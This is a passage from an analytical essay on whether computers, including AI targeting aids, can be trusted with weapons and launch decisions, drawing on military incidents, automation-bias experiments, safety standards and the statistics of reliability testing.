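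A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance. Patriots had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, destroying eight and probably the ninth. But the board also found that the identification equipment performed poorly, that batteries had too little information about the aircraft around them, and that crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system. It recommended giving operators more control. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries. This gave the Patriots millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even one error per million opportunities could have killed someone.

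Human error was decisive when the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, believed a fighter was descending towards them. One operator had reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport Flight 655 had left. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation concluded that stress may have led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The displays did not help, because they gave the altitude as a number and operators had to work out whether it was rising.

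A computer that compared the crew's reports with its own recordings might have prevented this. It might also have prevented what happened in December 2024, when another American cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both airmen survived. A Navy investigation released a year later found that the ship's identification equipment had faults, but also that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available.

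The Phalanx gun has a mixed record. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby, so keeping the computer under human control did not protect the ship. In 1991 the Phalanx on the USS *Jarrett*, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and a few rounds hit the battleship but killed nobody. In January 2024 a Phalanx shot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the USS *Gravely*, when there was almost no time left for another defence.

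### A system that saves lives by not asking

The clearest success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes the controls from a pilot and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. DefenceTalk reported that between 1992 and 2004, pilots flew 34 F-16s into the ground and 24 people died.

In *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, which appears to be an earlier count. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also credits the system with saving three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

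Some of the pilots were unconscious. Popular Science described two who passed out over Nevada within six months of each other. In another case, which Fighter Sweep reconstructed, an instructor saw a student's F-16 diving at 55 degrees but could not move its controls, and could only call on the student to recover. The instructor called again two seconds later, and during the third call the system pulled the aircraft up, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. At that speed and angle the aircraft was losing about 900 feet a second, so even over ground at sea level it would have crashed in less than ten seconds.

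The laboratory estimates that flying into the ground causes 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. A list of saves cannot confirm this, because it leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and occasions when it pulled up needlessly. A few of the pilots listed as saved might also have recovered by themselves. The case for automatic control is still very strong here, because a conscious pilot has little to lose from an unnecessary pull-up and an unconscious pilot cannot approve anything. The case is weaker for weapons, because an enemy can disguise targets or try to deceive the computer.

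### Targeting in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and American targeting data did not reflect the change.

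American forces chose many of their targets in Iran with the help of the Maven Smart System, a program made by Palantir. Klare (2026) explained in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines data from radars, satellites, drones and intercepted communications. It can produce a ranked list of targets and suggest which unit should attack each one and with what weapon. The White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Officers were supposed to review every target, so this was not autonomous control. The daily average doesn't show how long each review took, because many people worked at once and analysts had prepared some targets years earlier.

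Accounts differ on whether AI contributed to the attack on the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people who blamed analysts for missing new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. Klare cited a preliminary military assessment that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but considered AI's role unclear. Both accounts could be true, since a program that ranks targets from an outdated database will repeat the database's errors.

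Human judgement also failed in a more specific way. According to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, the databases contained warnings that information about potential targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources, both anonymous, said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late October. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and used AI more to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That is a reasonable response if the main fault was that nobody compared old records with new images, and if the AI does not rely on the same records.

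### How good a check is a person?

Psychologists have measured how readily people accept a computer's mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Half the students had a computer that told them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told this group that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

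The students who relied on the computer responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without a computer responded to 97% of them. Those with the computer also followed its wrong recommendations 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. If officers did the same, their approval would prevent only about a third of a computer's false activations. Officers differ from students and have more at stake, but in a related experiment, every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, and about two-thirds later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. Fogarty thought something similar had happened on the *Vincennes*, though there the false report came from a crew member.

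Human review can also become a formality. Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person a program called Lavender had marked as a militant in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was male. They said they knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts examined targets independently. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

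The incidents suggest that time alone does not make a person a good check.

| Computer's error | Time to judge | Other evidence | Did people catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack, 1979 | About 6 minutes | Radars saw no missiles | Yes |
| Failed chip, 3 June 1980 | 3 minutes 12 seconds | NORAD's screens were clear | Yes |
| Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | A few minutes | An attack with five missiles made little sense | Yes |
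| Tornado classified as a missile, 2003 | About 1 minute | No identification signal, which seemed to confirm the error | No |
| School listed as a base, 2026 | Usually 24 to 48 hours for the last review | Newer images and public listings, apparently unused | No |

The most important factor was whether people looked at information that did not come from the source of the error. The officers in June 1980 had only about three minutes, but they could compare the warning with another screen. Captain Will Rogers of the *Vincennes* had about three minutes and 40 seconds, and correct information was on the ship's own displays. The reviewers before Minab normally had at least a day, and the evidence that would have corrected them was on the internet.

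A human check also works best when waiting adds little risk. The officers who doubted the nuclear warnings could wait without losing the ability to retaliate, but the Patriot crew thought a missile would hit them in seconds.

### Gaps in the record

Governments keep many of these incidents secret. Borning wrote in 1987, more than three years after Petrov's false alarm, that he could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had ever produced one. Even the known American incidents go far beyond the famous cases. A Senate investigation found 147 false indications in the 18 months to June 1980 that were serious enough for officers to consider whether they might be an attack. False alarms were still occurring in 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

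The record includes only nuclear cases in which people caught the error, partly because a worse outcome might have left nobody to write about it. Four successes would be weak evidence anyway. If officers had only an even chance of recognising each false alarm, they would still catch four in a row one time in sixteen. The record is also biased in the other direction, because computers that work normally attract little attention, as do deaths that a faster automatic response might have prevented.

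Most of the known warnings also came one at a time, whereas Borning worried about several errors at once. He described a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when the American command in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. An American general reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's plan for a massive nuclear attack. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on exercise. No known false alarm from a warning computer has coincided with a similar combination of crises and alarming reports.

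## How safe would the system have to be?

To judge whether a computer was safe enough, people would have to decide how many failures to accept, even if they had a complete record of its past failures. Some people object to computers taking lives at any failure rate. For everyone else, there are three common standards. A government could set an absolute limit on failures. It could require the computer to do at least as well as the people it replaces. Or it could estimate the harm from both false activations and failures to act, and accept the computer if the expected total falls. People can easily switch between these standards in an argument without noticing, but the standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

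### Where the standards disagree

Imagine a warship whose crew decide when to fire its defensive gun. All the figures in this example are illustrative. In a year of fighting, the ship meets 1,000 harmless contacts and 10 missiles. Each false activation kills 10 people on average, and each missile that gets through kills 30. The crew fire at one harmless contact in 1,000 and let through 20% of the missiles:

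- expected deaths per year = (1,000 × 0.001 × 10) + (10 × 0.2 × 30) = 10 + 60 = 70

The navy could let one of three computers decide. One has a better radar and makes fewer errors of both kinds. The other two use the existing radar, one with a high threshold for firing and the other with a low threshold. The absolute limit is one false activation per 10,000 harmless contacts.

| | Harmless contacts fired at | Missiles let through | Expected deaths per year | Within the limit? | As good as the crew on both errors? | Less expected harm than the crew? |
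|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 70 | No | | |
| Better radar | 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| High threshold | 1 in 20,000 | 60% | 180.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Low threshold | 1 in 500 | 2% | 26 | No | No | Yes |

Under the absolute limit, the navy would have to choose the high threshold, which more than doubles the deaths, and reject the better radar, which would prevent 50 of the 70 deaths. Limiting only false activations is not enough, because a switched-off gun would meet that limit. The navy could also limit the number of missiles let through, but then it might have to reject every option, including relying on its own crew.

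The low threshold cuts total deaths from 70 to 26, but deaths from false activations rise from 10 to 20, and some of those killed may be airline passengers who have nothing to do with the war. A standard based only on total deaths would accept this trade. A limit on false activations, or a requirement to match the crew on both kinds of error, would protect the passengers.

A computer that outperforms the crew on every contact can still increase total harm if people use it more. Suppose the better radar made the navy confident enough to patrol busier waters, where the ship met ten times as many missiles and harmless contacts. Expected deaths would then be 200 a year instead of 70.

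### Targets in other fields

The best-known safety target is the one for airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a failure should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, which is about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

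This number applies to each possible catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems, not to the aircraft as a whole. British officials derived it for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave one in ten million. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. The figure therefore depends partly on a round-number guess about how many such failures are possible. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculation alone as sufficient.

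The billion-to-one figure leaves out design mistakes. The FAA does not count an error in the requirements or the program as a "failure", though an error can cause one. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers can use what the FAA calls development assurance, a set of planned checks on the requirements, design and code that become stricter as the possible harm increases. These checks regulate how engineers work, and nobody converts them into a failure rate. The FAA also excludes sabotage from the external events that engineers must consider. Parnas's main worries about missile defence were a wrong specification and a hostile opponent, so the figure is of little use in judging either risk.

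American studies have also proposed limits on the probability of accidental nuclear explosions. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes an early military study that assumed the public would accept such explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a maximum probability of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of American warheads, wrote a report on acceptable probabilities in 1957 that built on a 1955 Army study. By the late 1960s, officials were using so many methods that it was often unclear whether a probability was for one weapon or all of them, or for a year or a lifetime.

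Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, settled this in a letter of March 1968, two months after a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes the two limits:

- in normal storage and operation, one premature nuclear detonation in a billion per warhead lifetime;
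- in abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, one in a million per warhead exposure or accident.

A detonation counts if its nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The second limit assumes that an accident has already happened, so preventing bomber crashes does not help an air force meet it. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents. If each accident had involved one warhead that just met this limit, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would have been about one in 31,000.

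Walske's limits cover only component malfunctions, and only before the warhead receives its pre-arm signal, which in the letter was the acceleration of launch. If a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm, every warhead could explode over a city without breaking either limit.

Sandia's engineers soon concluded that they could not calculate whether existing warheads met the limits, because there had been too few accidents and too many kinds were possible. They showed visiting officials a "burned board room" of circuit boards, wires and switches that had behaved unpredictably in fires. In newer warheads, they added a barrier that keeps stray electricity away from the parts that cause detonation. A switch in the barrier opens only for a complex signal that is extremely unlikely to arise by accident. Another part is meant to fail in a fire before the barrier does, leaving the warhead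 unable to explode. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 accidents will fail together once in a million. This approach works well for a warhead in storage, which is safe when it cannot explode, but a ship under attack has no equally safe condition for its gun.

The main international standard for industrial equipment is IEC 61508, which has four safety levels. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*, the highest level means that a system fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times that it has to act. For systems that work continuously, it means between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion. Railway signalling often has to meet this level. The figures mainly cover random hardware faults. For errors in specifications and programs, the standard prescribes methods of work.

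Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is more sceptical about claims for software reliability. Under ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), inspectors should generally assume that a computer fails about three times in ten when called on, unless its owner can make a strong case for a better figure. However strong the case, the lowest failure rate that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system is one in 10,000, which only just reaches IEC 61508's top level. ONR says better software engineering might one day support a stronger claim. Until then, if a reactor needs two different systems for one of its most important safety functions, at most one should use a computer.

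The reactor figure covers only failure to act, so a designer could not apply it directly to a nuclear launch system, where false activation is usually the worse error.

### From a death toll to a failure rate

A designer could derive a limit for false launches from the number of deaths that a government was prepared to risk. Both assumptions here are illustrative:

- the government accepts at most 10 expected deaths a year from false launches;
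- a false launch, with the retaliation it provokes, kills 100 million people.

The first assumption is not arbitrary. If one hydrogen bomb killed a million people, the old military limit of one in 100,000 per year would also allow 10 expected deaths. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the answer:

- tolerable probability of a false launch = 10 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1 in 10 million per year

This limit is about 90 times as strict as the airliner figure. A launch computer that made one false launch per billion hours would have a probability of about 0.0000088 of making one in a given year, or 876 expected deaths a year. The limit depends heavily on the assumed death toll. If a false launch killed one million people, the limit would be one in 100,000 per year, very close to the airliner figure.

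The limit would also have to cover every cause of a false launch. If designers followed the Concorde method and assumed 100 causes, each could have a probability of at most one in a billion per year. If several states built such computers, the combined probability of a false launch from all of them would have to stay within the limit.

### What an alarm is worth

A low rate of false alarms does not mean that an alarm is probably true. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in a thousand. The sensor never misses a real attack. Bayes' rule, which combines the strength of the evidence with how likely the event was beforehand, gives:

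- probability that an alarm is real ≈ 0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

In a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be roughly 1,000 false alarms and one attack. An officer who believed the alarm would be wrong 99.9% of the time, even though the sensor could be described as "99.9% accurate".

A second sensor of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are fully independent. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, which is as rare as a real attack:

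- probability that two alarms are real ≈ 0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.5, or about half

A third independent sensor would raise this to 99.9%. These figures depend on the sensors being independent. If even one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that set off both sensors, a double alarm would be real only about 8% of the time. An even chance that the threat is real would be more than enough reason to shut down a reactor, but nowhere near enough to launch a nuclear weapon.

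The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. In a severe crisis the daily chance might be one in a thousand. A single alarm would then be real about half the time, and two independent alarms 99.9% of the time. A computer programmed to launch when the probability of attack reaches 99% would launch on two alarms in a crisis but not in a quiet week. That would be correct if the sensors stayed as reliable as before, but a crisis brings more aircraft, exercises and rumours to misread. If each sensor's false alarms became ten times as common, two alarms together would be wrong about one time in eleven.

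So a launch computer would need an estimate of how likely war was that day, and nobody has good data for making one. During the moon alarm of 1960, an officer in effect improved such an estimate by asking where Khrushchev was.

### The cost of failing to act

Engineers who work on nuclear weapons call their task the "always/never" problem, because a weapon must always work when its owner intends and never otherwise. Weaver explains that every added safeguard is another part that might fail and turn the weapon into a dud. In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers wanted to put sensing devices on missile warheads so that they could arm only after detecting the conditions of flight. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable.

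Dumbacher and Stoutland (2020), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, recommend that new digital systems meet clear thresholds for security and reliability before they join the nuclear forces. A launch system would need separate thresholds for false activation and failure to act, and the second depends on the weapon's purpose. When a ship's defensive gun fails to fire, sailors die who would have been saved. A retaliatory missile mostly cannot save the people already under attack, although it might destroy weapons that the enemy has not yet fired. Its main value is in deterring the attack, which depends on what the enemy believes. An enemy who expected 10% of the missiles to fail would still face ruinous retaliation. A state with many missiles that can survive a first strike can therefore tolerate a fairly high rate of failure to act in exchange for a very low rate of false launch, while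 a ship relying on its gun for defense cannot.

### As good as which people?

Requiring the system to match human performance avoids having to set an acceptable number of deaths, but the standard is hard to apply to nuclear decisions because there is hardly any measure of how often people get them wrong. Rowan notes in *A Perfect Record* that there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation or a mistaken or unauthorised launch. That record is compatible with very different levels of risk. If the chance of a mistaken launch had been 1% every year since the moon set off NORAD's alarm in 1960, the world would have had about an even chance of getting through the 66 years without one. If such a launch killed 100 million people, a 1% annual risk would mean an expected toll of a million deaths a year, or 100,000 times the limit in the example above.

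Other evidence does not narrow the range much. Officers recognised all four of the best-known false alarms, while the students in Skitka's experiment followed 65% of the computer's wrong recommendations. Drills do not help much either, because officers usually know nothing terrible will happen. Even in civil aviation, where crews fly every day and investigators study accidents closely, the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. It asks instead for evidence that a crew would recognise a warning and could reasonably be expected to respond in time.

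It is also unclear which people to compare with the computer. The baseline could be an average officer on a quiet night, an exhausted one in a crisis, or one whose work a computer checks for mistakes. In most of the nuclear incidents, a computer raised the false alarm and people rejected it, so the realistic comparison is between a computer alone and a computer with people checking it.

Supporters of delegation can fairly point out that nobody has shown that the existing arrangement meets an absolute limit either. If sensors gave one false alarm every thousand days, officers could approve no more than one false alarm in 3.65 million without exceeding the limit of one false launch in ten million years. No conceivable record could show that officers are that reliable, so it would be inconsistent to reject a computer for lacking the same proof.

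But this argument does not justify removing the officers. If they reject even some false alarms, requiring their approval reduces false launches, as long as designers do not relax their own standards in response. The case for removing them has to be that they would fail to answer some attacks in time.

### When one failure is too many

An average failure rate is a good guide when failures are fairly frequent and people can recover from them. After an airliner crashes, investigators look for the cause and airlines correct it in the rest of the fleet. The launch computer with 10 expected deaths a year would kill nobody in almost every year, but in one year it might kill 100 million people, perhaps leaving nobody to correct the fault. A ship's gun that killed 10 people every year would have the same average. Someone who counts every life equally could reasonably call the two systems equally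 bad, but the navy could repair the gun after the first death.

An average failure rate also doesn't show when failures are most likely. The FAA's figure is an average over the whole working life of a type of aircraft. A warning computer could have an excellent average over forty calm years and still be dangerous in the one week when its sensors were most prone to error and its owners were most inclined to believe it. The choice of period matters too, since a rate of one false launch in a thousand years means almost a 10% chance of at least one in a century.

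The calculation itself may also be wrong. Suppose engineers calculate that the yearly probability of a false launch is one in ten million, but there is one chance in a thousand that they have overlooked something that makes it one in a hundred:

- overall yearly probability ≈ (0.999 × 0.0000001) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

This is about a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible oversight. Garwin's estimate of one accidental launch in 190 billion years had the same weakness.

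Three safeguards on a hydrogen bomb failed together in 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the bomb fell. Weaver recounts that the bomb had four safety mechanisms and that the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of them, leaving one low-voltage switch to prevent an explosion. If each mechanism had failed independently in one accident out of a thousand, three would have failed together in about four accidents out of a billion. Once a calculated risk is that small, engineers will usually reduce the real risk more by looking for what they have missed than by lowering the calculated risk further.

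## Can testing show that it is that safe?

The most direct way to find out whether a computer meets a failure limit is to run it many times and count the failures. If the limit is strict, a good system will usually finish its tests without failing at all, so testers need to know how many successes in a row are enough. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and no trial affects another:

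- probability of no failures in *n* trials = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testers who want 95% confidence choose *n* so that a system that only just misses the limit would have a 5% chance of passing. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

- *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

A navy that wanted to show that its gun lets through no more than 5% of missiles would therefore have to shoot down about 60 test missiles in a row. In the warship example, the limit on false activations was one per 10,000 harmless contacts, so the computer would have to ignore 30,000 in a row. Ten ships that each met 1,000 contacts a year could finish the test in three years. If the computer fired at one contact, the total needed would rise to about 47,000. Testing can also demonstrate the lowest failure rate that British nuclear inspectors accept for a computer, which is one failure per 10,000 times a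 reactor needs it. If each simulated emergency took ten minutes, running 30,000 of them nonstop would take about seven months.

Stricter limits take far longer to test. Showing that a system meets the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing, or 342,000 years. For the illustrative limit on false launches, one in ten million per year, it would take 30 million years.

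The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. The rule holds only if the system stays the same throughout, the trials resemble real use, and someone can recognise a failure. For weapons, these conditions are often harder to meet than the required number of trials.

### Why cleverer tests did not help

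In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a control system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy of the system until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take an average of 114 years, and testers could seldom afford more than ten copies.

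Testers normally correct a program when it fails, so they might extrapolate from its improvement instead of waiting for failures. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. One failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but the last error would be so rare that finding it would take 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last error would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

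Separate teams could also write three versions of a program, with the system using whatever output at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours, and testers could check each version's failure rate in about five weeks. But they would also have to show that the versions fail independently, which takes as long as testing the whole system. If the versions shared a fault that appeared once in ten million hours, a century of testing would have only about an 8% chance of revealing it.

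John Knight and Nancy Leveson found evidence that programmers make the same mistakes. They tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions shared far more failures than they would have if they had failed independently. This weakens the case for having different companies supply different stations for a missile defence, as the Eastport panel had hoped.

Butler and Finelli called the situation "a terrible bind" because engineers had to either accept lower reliability or give up measuring it by experiment. Their argument applies to failure rates below about one in ten million per hour and does not rule out measuring higher ones. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every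 case.

### What earlier evidence adds

In the same year as Butler and Finelli, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much confidence a period without failures should give. Their paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), used Bayes' rule. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at first, and the system has now run for *t* hours without failing:

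- probability of no failure in the next *s* hours = *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

So a system that has run for ten years without failing has only an even chance of running for another ten. A government would need about ten million years of failure-free operation to get the chance of a false launch in the coming year down to one in ten million.

This is too pessimistic when engineers have good reasons to trust a design. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such reasons count, but argued that they could not make up a shortfall of several orders of magnitude. Later researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to combine earlier evidence with test results without overstating the earlier evidence. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors can rarely justify so much detail, and if a system never fails in testing, the details they invent may determine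 the answer. With the conservative method, they state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars, for example, would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as American drivers. The figure comes from applying the zero-failure rule to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

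Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, supposed that a manufacturer had aimed to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers and was 90% confident of having succeeded. In the least favourable case, a car that missed this goal would be only just worse than a human driver, because driving would take longest to expose it. After *n* miles without a death:

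- odds that the cars are safe enough = 9 × e^(0.0000000108 × *n*)

A manufacturer who is 90% confident at the start has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or 19 to 1, takes 69 million miles without a death. A manufacturer who was only 10% confident would start at 1 to 9 and need 476 million miles. Higher initial confidence reduces the driving needed, but the manufacturer has to justify the 90% before the cars go on the road, for instance by thoroughly checking a simple backup system that can stop them. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim stronger than the original goal.

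Changing the cars or the place can greatly reduce this confidence. If the cars have driven 69 million miles in one city, how much more testing they need before being used in another depends on how sure the manufacturer is that the second city is no more dangerous for them. If the manufacturer is certain, they need no more testing. If it is 99% sure, they need about 19 million more miles without a death, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million. The same figures apply to a new version of the software. An army that moved a weapon to a new region would face the same problem with much less data.

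Strigini (2025) suggested looking for a backup claim to limit the effect of a small doubt about the main argument. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million missions, but if they are wrong, it might fail once in a hundred. Separate evidence that it would fail no more than once in 10,000 missions even if they are wrong would cut the overall risk from about one in a thousand to about one in 100,000.

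Records that do not distinguish false activations from failures to act can make a system look better than it is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can override a driverless car's plans. If an assessor's evidence allows that a good monitor might never raise a false alarm, then in the least favourable case one false alarm shows that the monitor is not good, and no number of later successes can restore confidence. Confidence can recover if the assessor can set a realistic minimum for each kind of error, but in one case this took a thousand times as many successes as were needed under a method that lumped the errors together.

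Salako and Muhammad also considered what happens when trials are not independent. A long run of successes may mean only that conditions stayed easy. In their model, confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, then falls towards zero. Decades of peace at a nuclear warning centre could be this kind of easy run.

### What happened with driverless cars

In 2021, *Certified Control* (2021) could still point out that the 20 million miles claimed by the robotaxi company Waymo fell far short of RAND's 275 million. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact* data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

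| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies that Waymo had about three crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Even if Waymo had been lucky and its true average over that distance were eight, that would still be 86% fewer than for human drivers.

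These are Waymo's own figures, but outsiders can check many of them. Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury to the federal road safety agency, and it publishes the numbers of the reports it used. Earlier studies found similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two by Kusano and colleagues. One found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the other, which covered 56.7 million miles, found the largest improvement at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for the general driving population.

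The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo covered, and that distance is just short of the 275 million miles RAND said would be needed even with no deaths. Zhao and colleagues note that companies usually update their cars while testing them, so the miles were not all driven by one system. The cars also drive only on urban roads that have been mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Still, a reasonable person could conclude that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers would on those roads.

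### Why weapons are harder to test

Road testing worked partly because crashes are common. Human drivers would have had about 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, so a difference in injury crashes was visible long before anyone could measure a difference in deaths. A company can also start with a few cars, and one failure usually harms few people. Crashes are usually obvious when they happen. Most importantly, the cars were tested under real conditions, carrying passengers on the streets where the company wanted to operate.

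Few warships have to shoot at an enemy missile. Navies can fire test missiles at them, but an enemy chooses different ones. A failure rate measured by random testing also doesn't predict how often a system will fail against an enemy. If a program fails on one input in a billion, random testing will almost never find that input, but an enemy who discovers it can use it every time.

It can also be hard to tell whether a weapon should have fired. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a car brakes and no crash follows, this does not show that braking was necessary. They would use data recorded beforehand to reconstruct what might have happened if the car had not braked. But after a gun has sunk a small boat, investigators may never learn what its crew intended.

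A nuclear launch computer could run in shadow mode, receiving live data and recording its decisions without being able to launch anything. In peacetime, every decision to launch would be an error, so false activations would be easy to recognise. But 50 years without one would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about 6% a year, which is 600,000 times the illustrative limit. Shadow mode would provide no evidence about whether the computer would fail to respond to an attack unless a real one happened.

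### Simulating billions of alerts

Simulation can supply enough alerts to test whether a system is that safe. Around 1980, American warning systems were producing about 100 serious false indications a year. At that rate, a limit of one false launch in ten million years allows one error in a billion alerts. To show that a system meets this limit, testers need it to handle three billion alerts without an error. Waiting for that many real alerts would take 30 million years. At ten simulated alerts a second, one computer would finish in about nine and a half years, and a thousand computers would finish in three and a half days.

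Butler and Finelli recognised this exception for systems that rarely receive an input. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach their target in 1.3 years. They did not think this would help much in practice, because such systems usually take longer to produce each answer, and testers must also check whether it is right.

That objection is weaker for simulated alerts, because whoever writes the simulation knows whether an attack is under way. The bigger problem is whether the simulated alerts resemble real ones. Let *s* be the failure rate on the kinds of alert that the simulator includes, *u* the share of real alerts that are of some other kind, and *f* the failure rate on those:

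- real failure rate = (1 − *u*) × *s* + *u* × *f*

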